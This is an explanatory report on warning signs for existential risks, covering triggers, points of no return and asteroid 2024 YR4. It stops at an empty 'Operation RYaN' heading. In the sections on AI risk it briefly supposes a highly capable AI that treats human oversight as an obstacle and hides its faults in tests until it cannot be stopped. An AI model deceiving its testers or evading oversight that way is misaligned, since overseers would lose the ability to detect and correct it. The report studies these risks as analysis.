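# Warning signs for existential risks, and when to commit to mitigation if the tipping point is unknown

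## Existential risks, warning signs and points of no return

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People can try to stop the catastrophe from starting (prevention) or, once it has started or become unavoidable, try to stop it from reaching global scale (response). Both take money and attention, and a time may come when further reliance on prevention does more harm than good. The practical question is what observation, agreed on today, should make people stop relying on prevention and commit to response. For some catastrophes, such a sign may appear in time, but for others it may appear only after the last chance to act, or never.

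The philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. A conventional world war does not qualify because humanity could eventually recover from it. Extinction clearly qualifies, but lost potential is harder to define, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys several competing definitions.

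Risk in this sense depends on what people know. Before the first atomic explosion, there was some concern that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people have to act on their best estimate at the time. A warning sign can change that estimate, and so raise the risk as people ought to judge it, even if nothing else in the world has changed.

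People have learned to live with epidemics, car accidents and chemical plant leaks through repeated experience, because each disaster leaves survivors who can work out what went wrong. Bostrom argues that this trial and error fails when the first error is final. Extinction leaves nobody to learn from it, and a society that has permanently lost its potential cannot use the lesson to regain it. He concludes that the reactive approach ("see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience") will not work, and that people have to foresee new threats and accept the moral and economic burdens of acting against them early.

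The same argument applies to warning signs. A weather service knows how far to trust its storm warnings because it can check them against many past storms. No such record exists for existential catastrophes, so nobody can say from experience which signs precede them or how reliable those signs are.

The argument applies only to learning from the completed catastrophe. People could still learn from its early stages, if there are any, and from smaller disasters of a similar kind. A pandemic that ended in extinction would have begun as an outbreak, and people know a good deal about outbreaks. Responders do limit damage, and the argument is against waiting until the damage appears to start planning.

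### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence, all of which must fail for extinction to occur. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen, for example by deflecting an asteroid. Response makes a catastrophe less likely to become global, for example by containing an epidemic while it is small. Resilience makes it more likely that some people survive a global catastrophe and recover from it, for example through shelters and secure food supplies.

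The three layers give a simple formula for the probability of extinction from a given risk:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. With invented values of 10% for c, 20% for g and 5% for e, the probability of extinction is 0.1%. If a sign makes it certain that prevention has failed, c rises to 100% and the probability of extinction rises tenfold, to 1%. More prevention cannot lower that figure, so any further effort has to reduce g or e. A switch to response is meant for this situation, but real signs seldom raise c all the way to 100%.

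Cotton-Barratt and colleagues remark that the boundaries between the layers "aren't crisp" and that one activity may help at several stages. For example, astronomers who spot an asteroid early make deflection possible and also give people time to reduce the harm in advance. The paper does not count detection as response, because no damage has yet occurred, but work done beforehand to reduce the damage does belong to the response layer. Committing to response can therefore come before the harm begins. For a large asteroid it should, since the damage is global almost from the moment of impact.

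"Mitigation" has two meanings. UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017), from the UN's disaster-risk office, defines it as lessening the harmful effects of a hazardous event, for example through hazard-resistant construction. In climate policy, it means prevention. The climate panel's glossary, reproduced in Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Climate Change) Mitigation*, defines it as human action to reduce greenhouse gas emissions or enhance the sinks that absorb them. From here on, this report uses "mitigation" to mean response and "cutting emissions" for the climate sense.

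### Signs, shots, indicators and triggers

A warning sign is an observation that raises the estimated probability of a particular catastrophe. In symbols, an observation E is a warning sign of a catastrophe C when P(C | E) > P(C), or equivalently, when E is more likely if C is coming than if it is not.

Writers on existential risk often use "warning sign" more loosely. According to the EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a topic page on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, some people apply it to any event that increases concern about a type of existential risk, which would include a very persuasive book. Decisions about when to act should depend on evidence rather than concern, because a book may frighten its readers without giving them any new evidence, and measurements that are strong evidence may frighten nobody.

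A warning shot is a harmful event, short of existential catastrophe, that raises concern about worse to come. The EA Forum page uses a narrower definition, which requires the event to be a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk through the concern it causes. Under that definition, a disaster from which nobody learned anything would not count as a warning shot, which makes the term unhelpful for asking whether people learn from disasters. The page also lists "fire alarm", for a sign that creates common knowledge of the danger, so that everyone knows that everyone else has seen it too. According to the page, people sometimes use both terms as synonyms for "warning sign".

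An indicator is a quantity or event that people choose in advance to watch. A trigger is a stated value of an indicator, joined to the action that must follow when it is reached. An invented outbreak shows how the terms differ:

- Virologists find that a bird virus has started to pass between mammals. This is a warning sign.
- The virus kills several thousand people in one region and alarms governments elsewhere. This is a warning shot.
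- A health agency decides to count, every week, the human cases with no known contact with animals. The count is an indicator.
- The agency commits itself to starting vaccine production if the count reaches fifty in each of two countries. This is a trigger.

Triggers already exist in other fields. For WFP, the UN's food-aid agency, early action means acting to prevent or reduce the impact of an imminent hazard "when forecast triggers are reached". In AI policy, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary. One of its examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. In the commitment, these protections are called "mitigations", but their purpose is to stop the catastrophe from starting. Reaching that trigger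 therefore strengthens prevention without moving anyone to response, which would need a different kind of trigger.

Any trigger can fail by raising a false alarm when no catastrophe is coming, or by missing a catastrophe and giving no warning before it happens.

### Tipping points and points of no return

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system's own feedbacks move it to a different state. Global Tipping Points (2023) says that change becomes "self-perpetuating" at this threshold, and its definition allows for gradual or reversible tipping. A point of no return is the last moment when available action could still prevent the catastrophe. The two are easy to confuse. Scientific American, reporting on a paper in *Nature Climate Change*, describes widespread confusion about what a tipping point is, and calls the threshold a point of no return in its own summary of the early research.

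In *Target Atmospheric CO2*, Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2008) distinguish a "tipping level" from a point of no return. The tipping level is the amount of climate forcing (the push on the planet's energy balance) that will produce a given consequence if it lasts long enough. The point of no return is a state of the climate beyond which the consequence is inevitable even if the forcing falls. Because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, the forcing can exceed the tipping level for a while and come back down before anything irreversible begins. Atmospheric carbon dioxide was then 385 parts per million, above their proposed initial target of 350, and one of their scenarios brought it back below 350 after about a century. They warned that an overshoot lasting centuries would let heat penetrate so deep into the ocean that recovery without dramatic effects would become unlikely.

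More recent mathematics supports the distinction. Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, cite earlier work showing that a system can pass a tipping point and return safely if the overshoot is small and slow enough, and they extend the result to systems that affect one another. The tolerable size of an overshoot falls with the square of its duration. They illustrate this with simplified models of the Atlantic circulation, the Amazon and the Greenland ice sheet, which show that safe overshoot is possible in principle but not how much the real ice would tolerate.

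Hansen and colleagues thought the tipping level was easier to estimate than the point of no return, because the Earth's past shows how the climate settled under known forcings. They called points of no return "inherently difficult to define". This is awkward for planners, because the point of no return is the deadline for mitigation.

The point of no return also depends on what people are able to do. *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016) distinguishes a "breaking time", when conditions can no longer support the old stable state, from the later point of no return. Between the two, the system can still be rescued. In one example, experimenters dilute a yeast population at regular intervals until it begins to crash. Quickly adding enough new cells can still save it, so the point of no return comes only when the whole population has died. Without a supply of new cells, the same population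 would reach the point of no return earlier.

The point of no return can also come well before anything dramatic happens. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date that matters for AI risk is the day people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, perhaps years before superhuman AI is in use. That date may depend on politics as much as on technology. A comment on the online post *ai timelines and points of no return* discusses a "soft" point of no return, at which people could still switch the systems off in theory but no longer have the political will. The commenter objects that political will fluctuates, so its absence today cannot mark a point of no return.

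The objection is right in a narrower sense, because a deadline of this kind is a forecast about people and can be wrong in either direction. Anyone who names a point of no return should say which actions they assume are available.

### The timeline

When a catastrophe gives warning, its cause begins first, and a sign becomes detectable some time later. Observers then confirm the sign, somebody decides to act, and the action takes effect. The catastrophe follows unless the action takes effect before the point of no return. The dates below are invented.

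| Moment | Year |
|---|---|
| Cause begins | 0 |
| Sign becomes detectable | 10 |
| Observers confirm the sign | 13 |
| Decision to act | 15 |
| Preventive action takes effect | 23 |
| Point of no return | 30 |
| Catastrophe reaches global scale | 36 |

Usable warning time is the time between the first detectable sign and the point of no return, minus the time needed to confirm the sign, decide and act. In this example, the point of no return comes 20 years after the sign, and the three steps take 3, 2 and 8 years, which leaves 7 years to spare. If the point of no return came in year 20 instead, only 10 years after the sign, the usable warning time would be minus 3 years, and the sign would come too late for prevention despite being just as visible.

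Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, express the same comparison as a ratio. They define an emergency as risk multiplied by urgency:

E = p × D × τ / T

The risk is the probability p of the bad outcome times the damage D. The urgency is the reaction time τ divided by T, the time left to intervene. When τ / T is greater than 1, they write, "we have lost control". In the invented case, τ / T is 13/20, or 0.65, and with the earlier point of no return it is 13/10, or 1.3.

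They applied the idea to the climate themselves. They estimated that reaching net zero emissions would take 30 years at best, and argued that the time left to prevent tipping could already have shrunk towards zero. Even then, they thought we would still have some control over how fast the damage builds up. They estimated that about ten metres of sea-level rise, to which the world may already be committed, could take 10,000 years at 1.5 °C of warming but less than 1,000 years above 2 °C. So cutting emissions could still be very valuable even if it came too late to prevent tipping, because it would slow the harm.

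The timeline also shows the harm in switching from prevention to response at the wrong time. Suppose people abandon prevention in year 12, before anyone has confirmed the sign. Preventive action takes 8 years to work, so a programme begun as late as year 22 would still have succeeded. If the sign was real, they have let an avoidable catastrophe happen. If it was a false alarm, they have spent resources on an unnecessary response and weakened their defences against the same risk in future.

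Suppose instead that they wait until year 30. Any preventive programme begun after year 22 could only finish too late, so the money spent on it is wasted. The response also starts late, which can matter far more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that when harm grows exponentially, as in an epidemic, responders may achieve much more by starting early. If cases double every three days, to take another invented figure, a 30-day delay means ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many cases. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise keeping response capabilities and contingency plans ready to shorten the gap between detecting the damage and acting on it.

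Response also has a deadline, which may fall before the point of no return. If the response in the invented case takes 16 years to build, work on it has to start by year 20 for it to be ready when the catastrophe becomes global in year 36. But a new preventive programme started in year 20 could still succeed, so anyone who waits for proof that prevention has failed will start the response too late. Prevention and response therefore have to continue side by side for at least a few years.

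## Deciding whether a risk can give usable warning

Prevention and response can run side by side only if there is time for both, and some catastrophes would leave time for neither. Before choosing indicators or triggers, people therefore need to sort risks by the warning each one allows. They can ask four questions about a risk:

- Is there a precursor that somebody could observe?
- Do scientists understand the mechanism well enough to know what the precursor means?
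- How long is the lead time between the first detectable sign and the last moment when action would help?
- How long would it take to confirm the sign, decide what to do and do it?

The usable warning time is the lead time minus the time needed to confirm, decide and act, so it differs from one action to another. Suppose astronomers find a comet three years before it would hit the Earth. They need six months to confirm its orbit, and governments need another six months to decide what to do. A deflection mission would take seven years to build and fly, so its usable warning time is 3 − (0.5 + 0.5 + 7) = −5 years. Stockpiling emergency food would take eighteen months, so its usable warning time is 3 − (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 0.5 years. Since deflection would come too late, these governments should put their effort into food from the start.

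Preparation can make a short warning usable. If a finished spacecraft were already in storage and needed only eighteen months to reach the comet and push it off course, two years' warning would leave half a year to spare for deflection too. Paul Chodas, director of the Center for Near Earth Object Studies at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told Aerospace America that two years' warning of a comet is "really, really short unless you've prepared a lot on the ground".

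### Knowledge and indicators

The questions about precursors and mechanisms give a two-by-two grid. A risk counts as well studied if scientists have spent decades testing models against real examples and broadly agree on which causes would bring the catastrophe about. An indicator counts as predictive if people can measure it and it gives months or years of notice before deaths on a very large scale. Each cell calls for a different approach:

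| | Predictive indicator | No predictive indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Well studied | Set a trigger | Keep protection in place permanently |
| Not well studied | Watch the indicator and study what it means | Work from theory |

An asteroid on a known orbit belongs in the top left cell. A nearby gamma-ray burst belongs in the top right. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) includes such bursts among the stellar events that could badly deplete the ozone layer. Astronomers know a good deal about them, but the radiation travels at the speed of light, so the first sign of a burst would arrive together with the damage. A supervolcano belongs in the bottom left. Instruments can record swelling ground and small earthquakes, but nobody has measured the run-up to a super-eruption, so nobody knows which readings would signal one.

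The grid leaves out time, so the other two questions are needed. Astronomers understood the hypothetical comet well and could measure its orbit, but it was too late to deflect it.

### Seven risks and three classes

The table applies all four questions to seven risks. Outside the asteroid row, the times are rough judgements.

| Risk | Precursor | Mechanism | Lead time | Time needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
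| Large asteroid | Its orbit | Well understood | Usually years to decades | Years to decades to deflect it |
| Supervolcano | Earthquakes, swelling ground | Partly understood | Unknown | Years to build up food reserves |
| Pandemic | Unusual illness | Well understood for natural diseases | Weeks, or none | Months for a vaccine |
| Nuclear war | Political crisis | Escalation is hard to predict | Minutes to months | Months to years to prepare for famine |
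| Abrupt climate change | Changes in ice, oceans and forests | Partly understood | Perhaps decades | Decades to cut emissions |
| Advanced AI | Test results, minor incidents | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vacuum decay | None | Theory only | None | No known action |

Of the risks considered here, asteroids are the most likely to give usable warning. SpaceNews reported that Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defense officer emeritus, expects a successful search to reveal a threat "years, even decades, in advance". Astronomers have identified the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimated 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid of that size will hit the Earth in the coming century.

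The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) compares this notice with the time each defence requires. Ramming an asteroid with a spacecraft, or setting off a nuclear explosion near it, takes years to decades of warning. Gentler methods, such as using the gravity of a nearby spacecraft to pull the asteroid slowly aside, usually take decades. The council also found that no technology of the time could stop the very largest impactors, so even a long warning of one would be useful only for response.

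The same is true of supervolcanoes, since nobody can stop an eruption. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that estimates of the frequency of eruptions as large as Toba, 74,000 years ago, range from one every 60,000 years to one every 6 million. He also reports that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause human extinction. Volcanic unrest often subsides without an eruption, so false alarms are likely.

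Whether a pandemic would give usable warning depends partly on when symptoms appear. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios, both more likely to involve a human-modified agent than a natural one. In the "wildfire" scenario, disease disrupts food, water, power and policing. Doctors would see patients early on, but they might have only weeks to act on the warning. In the "stealth" scenario, an agent with a long incubation time and no early symptoms spreads to most of humanity before people fall ill. Counting the sick would then give no usable warning, so any sign would have to come from another source, such as genetic testing of sewage.

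A nuclear war might follow weeks of political crisis, but most crises end peacefully, and a launch by mistake might give leaders only minutes. The famine that could follow would develop more slowly. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, although modellers disagree about how much smoke there would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States would kill over 5 billion people, while another team predicts much less severe effects. The war itself would be the warning sign for famine, and survivors would have some months to ration food and change crops.

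Climate scientists have many indicators to watch, but they do not know exactly where the thresholds lie. And if reaching net zero takes 30 years, as Lenton and colleagues estimated, even a 20-year warning could come too late for net zero to prevent tipping.

Advanced AI is the hardest risk to classify, partly because many leading researchers think a catastrophe is highly unlikely. In the scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh links most directly to extinction, people lose control of a highly capable system that treats human oversight as an obstacle. Tests might expose such a system early, or it might behave well until nobody could stop it. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, would spread at nearly the speed of light and give no warning.

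These answers suggest three classes:

- Warning expected: most large asteroids.
- Warning possible but unreliable: supervolcanoes, visible pandemics, nuclear war, abrupt climate change, long-period comets, and AI systems that show their faults in tests.
- No warning expected: vacuum decay, gamma-ray bursts, stealth pandemics, and AI systems that hide their faults.

The classes apply to scenarios, so one risk can fall into two classes. Waiting for a sign before responding is reasonable only when warning is expected. When warning is unreliable, people can still set triggers, but they also need some preparations that don't depend on them.

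### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroids also provide a real case of triggers that people agreed on in advance and then used. Two international groups share the work. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) brings together observers and orbit modellers, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies. They proposed three thresholds in their *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017):

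| Action | Probability of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit |
| Preparedness planning begins on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The groups gave their reasons in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*. They chose 1% because it is a compromise between being "overly alarmist" and warning too late, and because the public and governments can understand it. They set the limit for ground preparations as low as 20 metres because an asteroid about 18 metres across did surprising damage in Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013. Missions get the longest horizon because spacecraft need decades of lead time, where possible, to study an asteroid before anyone tries to move it.

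Under these rules, planning for prevention starts at 1% and continues after planning for response starts at 10%.

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and monitoring centres soon identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. By 27 January 2025 the probability of impact had reached 1.2%. Three centres calculated it independently, and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) began preparing a notification only once all three agreed it had passed 1%, according to the *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). IAWN issued the notice on 29 January, with the probability at 1.3%. Kofler's *Near Earth Asteroids*, an account from the UN's space office, records that no asteroid had met the notification criteria before.

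Asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how a trigger works when the evidence keeps changing, although it was never an existential risk. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put its size at 40 to 90 metres and warned of blast damage up to 50 kilometres from the impact.

The size estimate straddled the 50-metre threshold for mission planning. SMPAG met on 31 January and decided it was too early for immediate action. On 5 February, with the probability at 1.6%, its members began discussing activities but judged it "premature" to recommend specific missions. They planned to review this by early May, when the asteroid would be fading from view, or sooner if the threat grew. Notification had been triggered automatically, but the trigger for missions left room for judgement. The James Webb Space Telescope later measured the asteroid at 60 metres, plus or minus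 7, which would probably have put it above the threshold.

The probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues describe in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) how a full moon had stopped observations for about a week, after which only larger telescopes could provide useful measurements. Those measurements brought the probability below 1% by 21 February and to 0.004% by 23 February. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) ended the alert the next day.

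It is normal for the estimated chance of impact to rise and then collapse when an asteroid is going to miss. The places where the asteroid might be on the day can be treated as a strip in space, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if the strip crosses it and is a million kilometres long (the strip lengths here are invented), the chance of impact is about 1.3%. If better measurements shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. Once the strip is short enough to miss the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. A rising probability is no reason to expect a further rise, because a sound estimate already allows for what later measurements might show.

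IAWN said in its January notice that the impact probability could reach a couple of tens of percent by the end of the observing season, but would more likely drop back below 1%. If 20% and zero had been the only possible outcomes, a starting estimate of 1.3% would have implied a 6.5% chance of reaching 20%. Waiting a few weeks was therefore very likely to settle the matter, and the delay would do little harm.

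Waiting longer could have left much less time to act. After early April, the asteroid would not be visible to ground-based telescopes again until June 2028, only four and a half years before the possible impact. Barbee (2025) assessed missions to 2024 YR4 in August 2025, when only the Moon was still at risk. The best reconnaissance missions would launch in late 2028, which left about three years to develop one. Even with more than seven years until the possible impact, deflection appeared impractical, although missions to break up the asteroid could still launch between late 2029 and April 2032.

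The alert was a false alarm, since no impact was coming, but the threshold had not failed. If the estimates are sound, about 99 of every 100 warnings issued at exactly 1% will be false alarms. That is tolerable when a warning leads to a notice and more telescope time. It would be much less tolerable if each warning led to an evacuation or an expensive programme, so the right threshold depends on what people have promised to do when the risk reaches it.

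Ruling out an impact with the Moon took longer. Observations in May 2025 left a 4% chance of a lunar impact, which could have affected satellites and people working on or around the Moon. The 1% threshold covers only the Earth, and IAWN's *Summary* (2026) records a February 2026 decision not to require formal alerts for impacts elsewhere, though a threat to people could justify a higher level of notification. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) used the Webb telescope to find the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026, as they report in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*. They predict that it will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, and they ruled out any impact with the Earth for the next 100 years. Ground telescopes could not have settled whether it would hit the Moon until two years later.

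de Wit and colleagues expect more such cases. New surveys will find many more small asteroids, which soon become too faint for telescopes on the ground. Better detection will then produce more warnings that nobody can quickly confirm or dismiss, unless astronomers also get more time on large telescopes.

The asteroid system also lacks a threshold for when to stop relying on a deflection mission and switch to response. Its existing thresholds only cover when to start planning. NASA officials noticed this problem in an impact exercise, where participants discussed possible actions without sufficiently considering the deadlines for going ahead with a mission. Their report recommends written criteria for deciding when a mission option is no longer viable.

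### Why a quiet past is weak evidence

Astronomers can count the asteroids that exist now, but people have to judge many other risks from history. A short history without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that one is unlikely. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year (an invented figure), the chance of getting through 80 years without one would still have been about 45%.

A long history can mislead in a different way, because nobody can look back on their own extinction. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the probability of catastrophes that destroy observers. The "shadow" is the part of the record that is missing because nobody survived to examine it.

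An invented example shows the size of the effect. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 10% chance of suffering a certain catastrophe over some long period. The catastrophe kills everyone in 90% of cases. About 100 planets suffer it, and 10 of those have survivors. The other 900 planets escape. Of the 910 planets that still have inhabitants, only 10 have the catastrophe in their history, so the survivors as a group would put its frequency at 1.1% when the true figure is 10%. In general, if the catastrophe has probability P and kills everyone with probability Q, the share of surviving planets with one in their past is:

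P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

As Q approaches 100%, this share falls to zero whatever the value of P. Survivors would find no past catastrophe in the record, whether such catastrophes were common or almost impossible. For disasters that leave plenty of survivors, Q is close to zero and the record is a fair guide to P.

One reply to this argument is that survival may itself be evidence of safety, because a planet is more likely to have inhabitants left if catastrophes are rare. In the example, the chance of surviving one period is 91%, against 100% if the catastrophe never happens, so surviving one period is only weak evidence. But the chance of surviving fifty such periods in a row is less than 1%, so surviving that many would be strong evidence that the danger was lower. The dispute is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence at all, since they could not have observed anything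 else.

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the chance of extinction from threats unrelated to human activity is below 1 in 870,000 per year. Even if that reasoning is sound, it cannot show that we are safe from newer dangers, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, which early humans did not face. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites Baum's caution that an old threat might do more damage now because modern civilisation has weaknesses of its own.

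The same selection affects the record of warning signs. Suppose a sign is followed by extinction half the time and by nothing the other half. Only people in worlds where nothing followed can look back on the sign, so their records show a false alarm every time.

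## Choosing the indicators and writing them down in advance

Survivors' records are a poor guide to which signs to trust, so people have to choose indicators by working out how the catastrophe would happen. They can trace the paths that lead to it, look for steps that several paths share, and find something to measure at those steps. They also need to judge how strong the evidence from each measurement would be.

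### Mapping the paths to a catastrophe

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) sets out a method of this kind for advances in AI. Experts list the milestones on the way to a chosen event, draw the connections between them, and pick out the milestones that lead to many others. These milestones are the early warning signs, or "canaries".

The choice of experts and questions matters a great deal. For human-level AI, Cremer and Whittlestone would invite computer scientists, but also developmental psychologists and specialists in animal cognition, who know the order in which mental abilities tend to develop. They advise against asking machine learning researchers directly for the milestones to human-level AI, which lies outside their expertise. These researchers can instead describe the limitations of the methods they use every day, and overcoming each limitation becomes a milestone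 for future systems. A larger survey can then show which milestones most experts accept.

The experts next draw a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows join the milestones. An arrow from A to B means at minimum that progress on A will allow further progress on B, and it can also mean, more strongly, that B requires A. Experts can draw their own graphs and merge them in discussion, or build one together and vote where they disagree. Either way, they have to state assumptions they might otherwise leave vague. Cremer and Whittlestone are wary of attaching numbers to the arrows when the question is very broad, since this could suggest more certainty than anyone has.

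Two kinds of milestone make good canaries. A hub has many outgoing arrows, so reaching it makes many other advances possible. A bottleneck is the only route to something important.

The paper illustrates the method with voter manipulation. Organisers would interview people who run online influence campaigns and ask what holds them back. In 2021 one plausible answer was that social media users stopped replying once they realised they were talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the advances that could make bots more convincing. Chatbots now converse fluently, so that limitation has largely disappeared. Anyone watching it would have had only a couple of years to prepare.

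The other illustration is high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that matches an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for economically useful tasks. Cremer and Whittlestone took the milestones from earlier interviews with 25 experts but drew the map themselves, and they call it "far from definitive". They identified three candidate canaries from the map: forming abstract representations whose parts can be recombined, storing and reusing knowledge flexibly, and reasoning about things that cannot be seen, such as intentions.

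None of the three is yet an indicator in the sense used here. Nobody could say on a given day whether a system had "flexible memory", for example, without first choosing a test and a threshold score, and different tests might give different results.

The same method works for catastrophes. A simple invented map of global famine might have four paths:

- A huge volcanic eruption puts sulphur into the upper atmosphere, sunlight weakens and harvests fail.
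- A nuclear war sets cities on fire, smoke weakens the sunlight and harvests fail.
- An asteroid throws up dust, sunlight weakens and harvests fail.
- A new disease spreads through the main grain crops and harvests fail.

Weaker sunlight is a step on three of the four paths, and satellites and ground instruments can measure it. Failed harvests are a step on all four, but by the time a harvest fails, farmers have lost months in which they could have planted hardier crops. The steps that most paths share tend to come late, so an indicator that covers more causes usually gives less notice.

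An indicator that appears late on the path to a catastrophe may still leave enough time to switch to response. If the sun had dimmed, for example, rationing grain and changing crops would help regardless of the cause. Prevention needs earlier indicators, which differ for each path.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge several problems with their method. Someone must first have picked the event to worry about. The next advances might follow a canary so quickly that nobody has time to use the warning. A good map of what AI still lacks could help developers fill those gaps, which would speed up the event the method is meant to warn of. The map may also be wrong. They would still rather watch a few too many false canaries than miss a real one, so they suggest a low bar for what counts as a canary. As with asteroid notices, a low bar is tolerable when meeting it triggers little action. Before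 a canary triggers anything expensive, people need to know how much evidence it provides.

### How much a sign tells

The standard measure of a warning sign is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the sign if the catastrophe is coming divided by the chance of seeing the sign if the catastrophe is not coming.

LR = P(sign | catastrophe coming) / P(sign | no catastrophe coming)

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, and a sign appears in 80% of the cases where the catastrophe is coming and 5% of the cases where it is not (these figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 80 / 5, or 16. A 1% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 99. If the sign appears, multiplying those odds by 16 gives 16 to 99, a probability of about 14%.

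A second sign of the same strength multiplies the odds by 16 again, giving 256 to 99, or a probability of about 72%. This works only if the signs are independent, meaning that within each group of cases, seeing one doesn't make the other more likely.

Signs often have a common cause. Suppose the second sign still appears in 80% of true cases and 5% of false ones overall, but whatever produces a false first sign also produces the second half the time. In true cases the second sign follows the first 90% of the time. Its likelihood ratio, once people have seen the first sign, is then only 90 / 50, or 1.8, and the probability rises from 14% to about 23%. If the second sign always accompanies the first, it adds nothing at all. The table follows 10,000 imaginary cases:

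| | Catastrophe coming | No catastrophe coming | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After one sign | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| After a second, independent sign | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| After a second, correlated sign | 72 | 248 | 23% |

The catastrophe remains unlikely even after the first sign appears, because it was unlikely to begin with. If the sign appeared in every true case instead of 80% of them, it would still raise the probability only to 17%. Keeping the 80% rate but reducing false appearances from 5% to 1% would raise the probability to 45%. When a catastrophe is rare, it is therefore worth looking for signs that seldom appear without it.

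False positives are also easier to estimate, because people can watch an indicator through ordinary years and count how often it appears when nothing follows. They have to rely on theory, including the causal map, to estimate how often it would appear before an existential catastrophe. If the map is right, a bottleneck has to appear in every case that leads to catastrophe, so its absence is reassuring. In the invented example, not seeing the sign lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.2%.

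Intelligence analysts tried to put numbers on such judgements during the Cold War. Ramsey and Boerner's *A Study in Indications Methodology* describes a first experiment in measuring how patterns of indicators relate to different types of hostile action. The study concerned the work of the National Indications Center, which was meant to warn of a possible attack on the United States before it had been set in motion. Looking at patterns, rather than scoring each indicator separately, lets analysts treat signs that usually occur together as one piece of evidence.

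### Indicator lists in intelligence work

Much of what people know about keeping indicator lists comes from strategic warning work. Cynthia Grabo was a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for 30 years. *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972) has separate chapters on indicator lists and on compiling indications. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo uses "indicator" for a step that an adversary might take before attacking, and "indication" for evidence that the adversary is taking it. A long list of indicators is therefore a theory about how an attack would begin, and it contains no evidence that one is coming.

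Some attacks would involve very few of the steps on any list of indicators. *Watchman for All Seasons*, an article on the CIA's website, compares two ways in which the Soviet Union could have attacked the United States. Mobilising all its conventional forces would have given analysts many signs to observe. A surprise attack with missiles alone would have needed so little preparation that indicators "might be virtually nonexistent". Seeing none of the listed indicators would therefore have been good evidence against the first kind of attack but almost no evidence against the second.

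Evidence of a coming attack doesn't always improve as the attack approaches, though many people believe it does. Grabo examines this belief in *Strategic Warning*. An attacker that has finished its preparations can sit still for days, giving observers nothing new to see, and may guard its secrets more closely as the date approaches. If a government sets a very high trigger because it hopes for near-certainty later, the trigger may never be met.

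The people reading the list can also make mistakes. Grabo (1987), in *Warning Intelligence*, discusses preconception and what she calls the cry-wolf syndrome. Analysts who are already sure that no attack is coming can find an innocent explanation for each sign as it arrives, and repeated false alarms can make decision-makers ignore the next one. Before the first alarm, analysts should tell decision-makers that a sign raising the probability to 14% will prove false about six times in seven, even if the analysts have judged it perfectly.

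Indicator lists also need permanent staff. According to The Cipher Brief, two former intelligence officers, John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, believe that American strategic warning has deteriorated because key posts were abolished, current events get too much emphasis, and specialised training has declined. Staff may have to watch an indicator for a rare catastrophe for decades with nothing to report, which makes their work easy to cut.

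### Operation RYaN

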